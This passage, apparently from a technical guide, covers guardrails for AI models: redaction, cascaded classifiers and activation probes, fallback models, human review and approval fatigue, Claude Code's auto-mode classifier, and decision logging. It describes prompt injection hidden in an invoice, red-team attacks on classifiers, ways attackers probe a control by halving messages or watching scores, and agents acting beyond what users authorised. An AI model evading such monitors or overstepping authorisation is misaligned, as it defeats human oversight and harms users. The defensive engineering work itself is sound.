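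Agyemang and colleagues tested 200 synthetic texts that identify someone by description, such as a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor. After redaction with Presidio and fixed patterns, 11% of the identifying phrases survived word for word. At least four consecutive characters of the phrase remained in 95% of cases, and in 94% when a small local model rewrote the text. This is a crude measure, since the word "wife" would be enough, and nobody tried to identify the people described. Still, the results show that a detector built to find names and numbers leaves most of this kind of description in place.

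Jathanna also asked a language model to recover the removed values. It recovered 1.5% of the values replaced with placeholders and, in 100 queries, none of those replaced with pseudonyms. These low rates are weak evidence of anonymity, because guessing a missing name is a different task from working out whom a text describes.

### Tuning each type of data separately

Some types of data have a built-in check. The last digit of a card number, for example, is calculated from the others with the Luhn formula. To check a number, a filter starts from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is a multiple of ten, as with 4111 1111 1111 1111, where the total is 30. A random 16-digit number passes one time in ten, so the check removes about 90% of the false alarms from order numbers and tracking codes.

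A checksum alone can't determine whether a string is a card number. "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" passes the check but contains no card number, while a card number with one mistyped digit fails it and may still reveal most of the real number. Hsu and Berlin therefore have their model judge the context first and leave checksums to a later step. *Hardening x402* (2026) reports that Presidio scores a pattern match 0.85 or 1.0, depending on checksum validation. These scores are fixed weights, not probabilities, so an operator can't use them directly in the cost rule.

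Detecting other types depends much more on the surrounding words. OpenAI measured Privacy Filter's recall on short English texts where a clue, such as "my home landline number", came before the value, came after it or was missing.

| Type | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Person | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Phone number | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Date | 89% | 50% | 22% |
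| Address | 41% | 37% | 21% |

The model hardly needs a clue to detect email addresses, and a simple pattern finds most of them anyway. It misses more than half of street addresses even with a clear clue, so an operator who must remove them should add patterns for local formats or tune the model on local examples. Unusual formatting also lowers recall, which was 63% when OpenAI put extra spaces inside the values.

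Operators can often improve recall with little effort by using information they already have. Yashwant and colleagues' system looks up the name of the person whose CV it is processing and removes it wherever it appears. Agyemang and colleagues found that Presidio and their patterns left 80% of employee IDs in the text, compared with 12% of personal names. A company knows the format of its own employee IDs, so one extra rule would probably catch most of them. For names not known in advance, Yashwant and colleagues added only the name-finding part of a language-processing model to their patterns. This removed every scored item from their short, uniform CVs and raised the median delay from 0.2 to 13.5 ms.

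A redaction system also needs a rule for uncertain detections. In its strict mode, Agyemang's system refuses the whole request if any detection has a confidence below 0.5. This prevents some leaks, but it blocks requests because of the detections most likely to be wrong. Redacting the doubtful span would usually do less harm, unless the task depends on that text.

### Secrets split across a stream

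When an application shows an answer as the model writes it, a sensitive item can be split across two chunks of text. If one chunk ends after the first eight digits of a card number, a rule that looks for 16 digits finds nothing in either chunk. A detector that rereads the end of the previous chunk together with the new one will recognise the number, but the user may already have seen the first half.

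The application therefore has to hold back any text at the end of the output that could be the start of a match. For a card number with spaces, that means at most the last 18 characters, which adds little to the buffer delay. A private encryption key can be more than a thousand characters long, but it usually starts with a fixed header, so the application can hold everything from the header onwards. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a guardrail that withholds the chunk that completes a match. This works for a banned phrase that is harmless until its last word, but withholding only the last four digits of a card number would leave the other 12 on the screen.

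Names, dates and phone numbers are harder because the clue may come after them. In OpenAI's example "442 222 47571 is my home landline number", a detector that must classify the digits as soon as they arrive can't use the words that follow. In the table, recall for phone numbers is 57% when the clue follows and 32% when there is none. Holding text until the end of the sentence would avoid much of this loss but make the wait longer.

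Restoring names has the same problem. If a placeholder in the model's answer arrives as "[PER" and then "SON_1]", the application has to wait for the closing bracket before it can put Maria's name back.

### When the request itself is the problem

Redaction works when the rest of the message is harmless. If the employee asked for a message that would frighten Maria Keller into paying, the control would replace her name with [PERSON_1], the model might write the threat, and the application would restore her name. The harmful intent remains after her name is removed, so the control has to block or escalate the request. If the hidden line in the supplier's invoice contains an instruction to forward files to a stranger, replacing the stranger's address with [EMAIL_1] doesn't help, because the application will restore the address before sending the email.

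Cutting the whole hidden line out of the invoice is more defensible, because the employee did not write it and still needs the summary. But the control has to remove the entire instruction, since the assistant may still act on half of one. If the detector cannot reliably tell where the instruction starts and ends, it is safer to withhold the document and tell her why.

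## Escalation to a second detector, another model or a person

Some messages are too suspicious to allow but probably too harmless to block, and redaction cannot fix them. A control can pass such a message to a more accurate detector, let a less capable model answer it, or ask a person to decide. Each option avoids refusing some harmless users, but may require more computation, produce a worse answer or make users wait.

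### How a cascade divides the work

In a cascade, a cheap first detector screens everything and a costlier second one judges only what the first flags. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of one check at each stage, and r is the share of traffic that the first stage escalates, the average cost per request is:

cost = c₁ + r × c₂

The error rates multiply. With D₁ and F₁ for the first detector's detection rate and false-positive rate, and D₂ and F₂ for the second's rates on the content that reaches it:

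overall detection rate = D₁ × D₂

overall false-positive rate = F₁ × F₂

A false block now requires both detectors to err, so the first can raise many false alarms without causing many false blocks. But it must miss little, because the second detector never receives what the first lets through. The overall detection rate therefore can't exceed the first detector's rate, D₁, however good the second detector is.

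Suppose the invented assistant's first detector flags 99% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and the second confirms 96% of the correct flags and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. The first detector escalates about 101,000 requests a day, and the second blocks 950 harmful and 999 harmless requests. This cascade catches as many harmful requests as the single detector in the running example, with a tenth of the false blocks. Precision rises from 8.7% to 49%.

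Error rates measured for the second detector on ordinary traffic apply to escalated inputs only if the two detectors err independently. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two differently prompted models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second detector repeated the first's verdict on 30% of the false alarms, the assistant would have about 30,700 false blocks a day instead of 999. The paper recommends a second stage that differs meaningfully from the first, such as a model from another provider or a rule-based check.

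Adding a first stage saves money if c₁ is less than (1 − r) × c₂. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) shows that this test can mislead when there are more than two stages. In its example, the stages cost 1, 2 and 100 per request, and the first settles 10% of requests. Under the test, it would have to settle more than half to save money. But removing it would increase the share of requests that reach the third stage from 10% to 20%, raising the average cost per request from 12.8 to 22.

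The share of prompts escalated also depends on the traffic. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a detector of 147 million parameters with one of 8 billion. On a safety test set, the small detector escalated 43% of prompts when it needed 95% confidence to decide alone, and 62% when it needed 99%. The share would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, which contains fewer difficult cases. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that narrowing the band of scores that triggers escalation reduces calls to the second stage but increases misses.

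### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (ICLR 2026) gives the most detailed public account of a cascade on live traffic. Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Since an answer can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the request, Anthropic replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads both. It checks the request first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model generates it. The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the old pair.

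To reduce the cost, the developers put a smaller exchange classifier in front. The second stage was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the first cost about a third as much to run. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. If one check by the second stage costs 1:

cost = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

first stage's share of the cost = 0.333 / 0.433 = 77%

Halving the number of escalations would have saved only about 12% of the total. Any large saving had to come from the first stage, so the final system uses an activation probe there instead. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter Google model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe averages its scores over recent tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it.

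The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. If the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives a total compute of 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.433. That matches the reduction in the paper.

In an ordinary cascade the second detector has the last word. Here the final score combines both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The scores are log-odds, so 0 means a 50% chance of harm. If the probe gives 3 (95%) and the classifier gives −2 (12%), the final score is 0.75, or 68%. A high probe score can therefore outweigh a low classifier score, and a false block no longer requires both to be wrong. The scores are averaged because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores correlated with each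 other. On its own, the probe stopped more red-team attacks than the smaller external classifier and almost as many as the Haiku one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

In the shadow run on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the queries the probe escalated. At the same rates, the invented assistant would run 55,000 second-stage checks and flag 500 requests a day.

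| Design | Computation, relative to the previous system | Share of production queries refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with activation probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system flagged more traffic than the cascade before it. The probe may be the cause, but the designs guarded different models at different times, so the table isn't enough to confirm this. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the final system's 0.05% with 0.38% for the original system and reports an 87% drop. As the section on measurement explained, the 0.38% was measured differently, so the table's 0.073% is the fairer comparison. The saving in computation is much clearer. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1% of that needed to run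 the model, down from 23.7%.

Red-teamers were offered up to $35,000 to extract detailed answers to eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts against the final system, participants found one such attack, which took 30 hours to develop. No attack worked on all eight questions, whereas four had against the older pair of classifiers. The designs are hard to rank with so few successes, but the large cut in computation did not obviously reduce robustness.

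### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* applies a similar idea to requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe reads the internal states of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes the input. The cascade allows requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and prompts a language model to judge the rest. It still misses any harmful request that the probe scores below the lower threshold, but the probe alone can also cause a false positive by scoring a harmless request above the upper one.

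The table compares the probe that the developers selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a detector.

| Test prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False positives | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False positives | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests | Misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Misses | 3.0% | 6.1% |
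| Known jailbreaks | Misses | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised as narratives | Misses | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither detector is always better, which is a good reason to combine them. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, although the error bars are wide. Sending more prompts to Flash beyond the best setting increased the error again, so Flash, the more expensive detector, was not always more accurate.

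The paper also reports a cascade that outperformed Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. If all prompts were equally long, escalating 8% of them would cost about one-twelfth as much as using Flash alone, so the one-fiftieth figure probably comes from a setting that escalated fewer or shorter prompts.

To choose thresholds, the developers gave the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. Harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones, so at the invented assistant's base rate, these weights would still make one miss count about 100 times as much as one false block.

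The two papers' results cannot be used to rank Anthropic's system against Google's. Anthropic's cascade checks whole exchanges about weapons of mass destruction, and its 5.5% is a share of live traffic. Google's experiments cover only inputs about cyberattacks, and its 8% is a share of test prompts that include many attacks. Anthropic compares the cost of its system with that of its own earlier designs, while Google uses a prompted language model as the cost baseline for its cascade. In both papers, a probe combined with a larger detector can do better than either alone. Alibaba's *PGuard* also offers this arrangement. Its monitor sits inside the model, sends flagged content to an external guardrail, and adds 0.82% to 2.26% to the end-to-end response time of a model with 122 billion parameters.

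### Answering with a less capable model

A fallback is an alternative to refusing a flagged request. When the control flags a request to a powerful model, a less capable model answers it instead. The operator relies on the less capable model being unable to give an attacker much dangerous help. That model does not judge whether the request is harmful. Anthropic has used fallbacks for its Fable 5 model, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes them for the coding agent Codex.

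According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the application reruns the blocked request on the weaker model, shows a notice, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, after which the same safeguards may react again. Material the user did not type may also cause the switch, because Anthropic's checks for Fable 5 cover files, search results and other such content.

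A false alarm affects many more answers if the session then stays on the weaker model. Suppose the invented assistant worked this way, with sessions of 20 requests, a 1% false-positive rate, independent errors, and users who never switch back. About 18% of sessions would switch to the weaker model, which would write nearly 10% of all answers. If the application returned to the stronger model after each flagged request, the weaker model would write only about 1%.

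Whether a fallback is worth this depends on how much less dangerous the weaker model is. With p for the probability of harm and M for the cost of a miss, as before, let k be the share of that harm the weaker model can still do, and L the loss to a harmless user who gets a worse answer:

cost of fallback = p × k × M + (1 − p) × L

Suppose a false block counts as a loss of 1, M = 200 and L = 0.3. If the weaker model can do 5% of the harm that the stronger one can, fallback has the lowest expected loss when the probability that a request is harmful is between 0.16% and 6.5%. If the weaker model can do half the harm, that range shrinks to between 0.3% and 0.7%. Fallback is therefore most useful where the stronger model's help is much more dangerous, as it may be in advanced biology. It does little for requests for abusive messages, which a weak model can write almost as well.

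Fallbacks also complicate testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. A tester who doesn't record which model wrote each answer will get an average of the two models' scores.

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a check that delays an answer, then either releases or withholds it. In an earlier version of the notice, OpenAI told users that they could retry with a faster model that might be less capable. A user who needed a quick, simple answer could switch models instead of waiting.

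### Human review as a queue

If the invented assistant escalates 0.5% of its requests to people, reviewers receive 5,000 cases a day. At two minutes each, these take about 167 hours. A reviewer who spends six hours of each shift on cases can handle 180, so the operator needs 28 reviewers every day, or about 39 employees if each works five days a week. Even if the 5,000 cases included all 1,000 harmful requests, four out of five cases would be harmless.

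Having enough total hours does not guarantee short waits, because cases arrive unevenly. Around the clock, the 5,000 cases keep an average of 6.94 reviewers busy. Call centres plan for this kind of load with the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability that a case has to wait. The average wait is then:

average wait = probability of waiting × review time / (reviewers on duty − average number busy)

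The table assumes that cases arrive at random at a steady average rate and that review times vary randomly around a mean of two minutes.

| Reviewers on duty | Share of their time spent reviewing | Probability of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99% | 98% | 35 minutes |
| 8 | 87% | 62% | 70 seconds |
| 9 | 77% | 37% | 22 seconds |
| 10 | 69% | 21% | 8 seconds |

Seven reviewers can handle the average load but have almost no spare time to catch up after a busy period. Adding an eighth cuts the average wait by a factor of 30. Real traffic also has peaks. If arrivals doubled for three hours, eight reviewers would fall behind by about 177 cases an hour, and the resulting backlog of 530 cases would take more than two hours to clear even if no new cases arrived.

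The two-minute review adds to the wait. Few people would wait that long for a chat answer, but an email to an unfamiliar address can usually be delayed. The operator also needs a rule for times when nobody is on duty. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval, and to fail closed when review is unavailable.

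The cheapest way to shorten the queue is to put a second detector in front of it. If that cut the escalated share from 0.5% to 0.05%, the rate in Anthropic's shadow run, human reviewers would have 500 cases a day, or about 17 hours of work. A larger share of those cases would be real attacks, provided the second detector did not discard them.

When people review the requests a detector flags, the share of harmful requests stopped is the detector's catch rate multiplied by the reviewers', just as it is with a second detector. If a detector flags 95% of harmful requests and reviewers stop only half of those, the system stops 47.5%, half as many as it would by blocking every flagged request.

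### Approval fatigue

Reviewers may become less careful over time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a person who reads each of five actions before approving it with a person who has clicked "approve" 300 times and misses the malicious action near the end. The paper argues that safety is greatest at some escalation rate below 100%, because each extra request uses up attention. Suppose an agent proposes 300 risky actions in a day, ten of them dangerous. If a reviewer sees only the 20 with the highest scores, including eight dangerous ones, and stops 90% of those eight, she prevents about seven dangerous actions. If she sees all 300 and stops only half of the dangerous ones, she prevents five.

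*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) offers some evidence of this from people who review code written by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least 5 percentage points over time, 65% approved more and 35% approved less. The paper's analysis of reviewers' comments suggests that they were checking less carefully, although a rising approval rate could also reflect learned trust in reliable agents.

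Even an attentive user can find approval prompts hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 cases actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. A useful prompt would state the effect, such as "this will delete 214 files outside the project".

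Operators can look for signs of reviewer fatigue in their logs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or whether complicated actions get no more time than simple ones. Operators can also test attention directly by inserting known harmful cases and measuring how many of them reviewers stop. Rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals may help, though neither shortens the queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overloaded review can go unnoticed for a long time until a failure exposes it.

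Attackers may also create fatigue on purpose, by flooding reviewers with requests or hiding a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses this risk and cites Microsoft's argument that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to people. Doing so reduces the number of prompts, but a detector has to decide which actions are uncertain, and people never see dangerous actions that it allows with high confidence.

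### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic tried to reduce approval fatigue in Claude Code, its coding agent, by having a cascade handle most approvals. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users had approved 93% of prompts for permission to run commands or change files. In auto mode, edits inside the project and tools that only read files go ahead without a classifier check. A classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests.

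The first stage is instructed to block when in doubt and answers with a single token. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons step by step before deciding. Both stages use the same model and the same input apart from the final instruction, so the second can reuse nearly all of the first's processing. The input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve something dangerous.

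| Test | Sample | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives on employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real actions that went beyond what the user authorised | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms, even though two stages from the same model might be expected to share mistakes. It also cleared about 11% of the correct flags, which lowered the share of real dangerous actions caught from 93.4% after the first stage to 83% for the whole cascade.

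The 17% miss rate is the most relevant because it comes from real sessions, but it is also the least certain. Nine misses in 52 actions give a 95% interval of 9% to 30%. The first-stage rate of 6.6% does not equal a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

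When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the application stops the agent and asks the user. Letting the agent retry first makes false blocks much less disruptive. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% and independent errors, about 55% of sessions with 200 harmless checked actions would contain at least one false block, but in most of them the agent would only have to retry.

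Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer approval rate of 97%. A careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly every action were harmless, so this rate does not prove that users are careless. A better test is whether people stop a dangerous command. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

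The study is strong evidence that people overlook dangerous prompts, but weaker evidence of how often they do so in their own work, because the testers used a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the comparison to support a change to its own product, and did not report false-positive rates for this test, in which a cascade that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

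Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, as judged by a model. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. It is easier to review these changes well when there are few other actions to approve.

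## Recording decisions so that engineers can understand them

When an employee appeals against a blocked email, an engineer has to find out why the control blocked it. The detector may have misclassified the email, the threshold may be too strict, the policy may be unclear, or the software may have failed. The employee sees the same message in every case, so the engineer needs a decision record to tell these causes apart. This is a stored account of the input the control received, which rule and version applied, and what action the control took.

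### One record, field by field

In the invoice example, the block message gave the employee the reference number 4821. The record under that number might look like this.

| Field | Value | What an engineer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Email tool, before sending | Which check acted |
| Detector version | Injection judge 3.2 | Whether errors began with an update |
| Policy version | Email policy 14 | Which rules applied that day |
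| Score | 0.62 | How likely the detector considered harm |
| Threshold | 0.08 | How close the decision was |
| Reason code | UNREQUESTED_OUTSIDE_RECIPIENT | Which rule led to the block |
| Matched span | Invoice, characters 1,204 to 1,291 | Which text set off the detector |
| Action | Block | What the control did |
| Delay | 410 ms | Whether the check came near its 2-second timeout |
| Mode | Enforced | Whether the decision affected the user or only went into the log |

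A reason code is a short label from a fixed list, so an engineer can count how many blocks each rule causes, which is hard with free text. This record stores the position of the matched span but not its words, which keeps the invoice's contents out of the log. The engineer needs the original invoice to see the matched words.

Records from the same request should share an identifier. Suppose the check on retrieved documents had scored this invoice at 0.01 and allowed it. The block at the email tool would be correct, but the document check would have missed the hidden line, and the engineer could find this only by reading both records. Controls should therefore also write a record when they allow content. With four checks per request, the invented assistant would write 4,000,000 records a day, or about 2 GB at 500 bytes each, which is cheap to store.

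### Finding the cause of a mistake

| Likely cause | Pattern in the records | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad detector | Harmless requests score far above the threshold, often with similar matched spans | Retrain or replace the detector |
| Bad threshold | Harmless blocked requests cluster just above the threshold | Move the threshold |
| Unclear policy | Reviewers disagree about cases with the same reason code | Rewrite the rule |
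| Software fault | The action contradicts the score, the score is missing, or every request has the same score | Fix the software |

A single record can reveal a software fault. If the score is 0.02, the threshold is 0.08 and the action is "block", something is broken, regardless of the email's content. Cloudflare's old proxy would have left thousands of records with a score of zero.

The other causes usually show up only in groups of records. Suppose reviewers uphold 200 appeals against blocked emails. If 170 of those emails scored between 0.08 and 0.12, a slightly higher threshold would have allowed most of them, though the engineer must check how many attacks score in that range before raising it. If most scored above 0.6, a threshold high enough to allow them would also let many attacks through, so the engineer needs to improve the detector instead.

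This diagnosis requires scores, but Faulkner and colleagues note that commercial guardrails often return only a decision. An operator who buys such a product can't easily tell a bad detector from a bad threshold.

### A decision table

A decision table lists the action for each combination of conditions. The bands below are based roughly on the earlier cost calculations, assuming a user who confirms doubtful emails and is wrong 5% of the time.

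| Row | Category | Probability of harm | Context | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Injected instruction | Below 0.1% | Email to an outside address | Allow |
| 2 | Injected instruction | 0.1% to just under 8% | Email to an outside address | Escalate to the user |
| 3 | Injected instruction | 8% or more | Email to an outside address | Block |
| 4 | Abusive language | Below 5% | Answer to the user | Allow |
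| 5 | Abusive language | 5% or more | Answer to the user | Block |
| 6 | Any | No score | Email to an outside address | Block |
| 7 | Any | No score | Answer to the user | Allow and alert an engineer |

A manager who can't read code can still object to row 7. A short program can test values on either side of each boundary and look for combinations that no row covers. Here it would find two, abusive language in an outside email and an injected instruction in an answer.

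Without a table, the 8% might be in a settings file, the rule for missing scores in the email tool's code, and a vague warning about outside recipients in a prompt. An engineer would have to read all three to find the same gaps, and would have to run the prompt to learn what it does in an untested case.

Policies written as prose can have gaps that are easy to overlook. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that classifies content against a written policy, and it includes a sample policy on spam. The sample policy defines levels SP0, SP2, SP3 and SP4, and it instructs the model to lower unclear cases by one level. An unclear SP2 case would therefore become SP1, which the policy does not define.

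The detector judges whether the employee asked for the email, and the table only specifies what action follows. A table also cannot easily describe a pattern across 20 requests that each look harmless. If one email triggers two categories, the table needs a rule for which action takes priority. Separate rows for every category, user group and kind of tool action would soon make it too long to read.

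### Classifying against a written policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The developer sends the model a policy along with the content, so changing a rule means editing text instead of retraining. An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples and never receives the policy behind the labels. The gpt-oss-safeguard user guide suggests policies of 400 to 600 tokens and warns that accuracy drops slightly when the model has to apply several at once.

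OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than the model, which also takes too much time and computation to run on all content. OpenAI uses small classifiers to select which content its internal version checks, and sometimes shows the user the answer before that check has finished. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computation.

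OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests the models on several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the model is right about every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general models they were built on. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, but if there were five and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each.

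Faulkner and colleagues ran the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model on 13 public datasets, many of them about prompt injection. On average, it flagged 6% of harmless items and missed 49% of harmful ones. Qwen3Guard, which has a built-in policy, did about as well, flagging 7% and missing 46%. Results varied widely between datasets, and a different policy text could change gpt-oss-safeguard's result, but these averages give no reason to expect that reading a policy makes a detector more accurate in general.

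### Recorded causes and written explanations

The software blocked the email in record 4821 because a score of 0.62 exceeded a rule's threshold of 0.08, and it can record those facts directly. An explanation such as "This email sends confidential invoices to an unknown person" belongs in a separate field, because a language model wrote it and it may not describe what produced the score. Osprey, an open-source rules engine that works with gpt-oss-safeguard, logs the rule that called the model, the category the model returned, and the model's rationale. The model can also return "confidence: high", but that is also generated text and should not go in the score field.

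OpenAI's user guide says that the model can "tell you why it made the decision it made". But OpenAI's technical report warns that the model's reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy it received.

The verdict can also contradict the reasoning. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guard models that identify a request as harmful in their reasoning but label it safe, or do the reverse. Wang and colleagues check whether the rationale applies the policy correctly and whether the verdict follows from it. A rationale could pass both checks without having determined the verdict. They also generated their training rationales with a model that already had the correct label, so those examples show how to justify a known answer.

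*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tries to counter the confirmation bias of language models that write explanations of verdicts, and reports that its own explanations passed a faithfulness test. Two newer systems, *RealGuard* (2026) and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, replace written reasoning with internal steps, so the application does not have to wait for the text. They produce an explanation only on request. It may describe the internal steps, but it cannot have influenced the verdict because it is written afterward.

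An engineer can test an explanation by changing the text it cites and running the check again. If the rationale for record 4821 cites the stranger's address, the engineer can replace it with the manager's. If the score stays at 0.62, the address was probably not the reason.

Some evidence suggests that guard models that reason are more accurate. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on five sets of prompts, guards that write out their reasoning averaged F1 scores of 80.5% to 81.6%, while the best label-only guard averaged 77.7%. However, the models differ in training data and size, so the written reasoning may not explain the gap. GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning scored 77.2%, slightly below the best label-only guard. OpenAI claims in its guide that asking for a rationale makes gpt-oss-safeguard reason more carefully, but gives no figures.

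The guide also says that rationales can make moderators' work easier, but again gives no figures. Wang and colleagues tested labels, not reviewers. A fluent explanation could instead persuade a tired reviewer to accept a wrong verdict. An operator could test this by adding verdicts known to be wrong to the review queue, showing the rationale for half of them, and comparing how many verdicts reviewers overturn in each half.

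### What programming interfaces return

When a control belongs to another company, the operator's record can hold only what that company's interface returns.

| Interface | Result when it finds a problem | What the record still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cybersecurity checks | The error code `cyber_policy` | Score, specific rule and matched text |
| OpenAI's moderation service | A flag and a score for each category | Matched text |
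| Llama Guard 3 | "Unsafe" and the violated categories | Matched text and a score in the written verdict |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Whatever the policy requests, such as a category, rule numbers, severity and a rationale | A calibrated probability |

*ExpGuard* (2026) describes Llama Guard's category labels. Labels like these allow different actions for different harms but don't show how close a decision was. Severity levels show how bad the content is, but not how likely the verdict is to be right. The cost rule needs both severity and likelihood, because severity helps determine how much harm a miss does. OpenAI's sample spam policy combines severity and confidence in one scale, where SP2 means "medium confidence" and SP4 means "maximum severity". An engineer who sees only that level in a record can't tell probable mild spam from possible fraud.

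A refusal code can also have more than one cause. According to OpenAI, `cyber_policy` can mean that access to a model has been temporarily suspended. For organisations whose data OpenAI does not retain, it can also mean that a check stopped one request. Rewording the request might help only in the second case. The error can arrive partway through a streamed answer, so the operator should also record how much text the user received.

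OpenAI lets developers attach an identifier for each user. If they don't, OpenAI could suspend the whole organisation over one person's suspicious activity. Anthropic advises developers to store an identifier with every call, so that they can find the content in question, and to hash any user identifiers they send.

### Detailed reasons and people who probe the control

A detailed reason for a block helps attackers as well as honest users, so the block message should give only the risk category and a reference number. The engineer who handles the appeal can use that number to look up the score and the matched span in the record.

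Hiding the matched span offers limited protection, though. Suppose one sentence in a 16-sentence message causes the block. Showing the span would reveal that sentence at once. Without it, an attacker can send half of the message, see whether it passes, and keep halving the part that contains the sentence, which takes four more attempts. Few honest users would do this. A limit on repeated attempts therefore protects the control better than a vague message does.

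Hiding scores matters more than hiding categories, because an attacker can use scores to tell whether a new wording came closer to passing, even when the control still blocked it. But if the detector is an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, an attacker can run a copy and read its reasoning, so the operator can hide only the policy and the thresholds.

### Logs that hold sensitive text

To improve a detector, engineers need examples of its mistakes, but those examples may contain medical details, passwords or trade secrets. A company that logs everything creates a new collection of sensitive text that someone could steal.

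Hashing replaces a text with a fixed-length code. The same text always gives the same code, so an engineer can count repeated attacks without reading them. But changing one letter changes the code completely, so an engineer can't use the codes to find similar attacks. Short values are also easy to recover by guessing. A graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second could try every ten-digit phone number in ten seconds. Including a secret key in each hash, and storing that key away from the log, prevents this.

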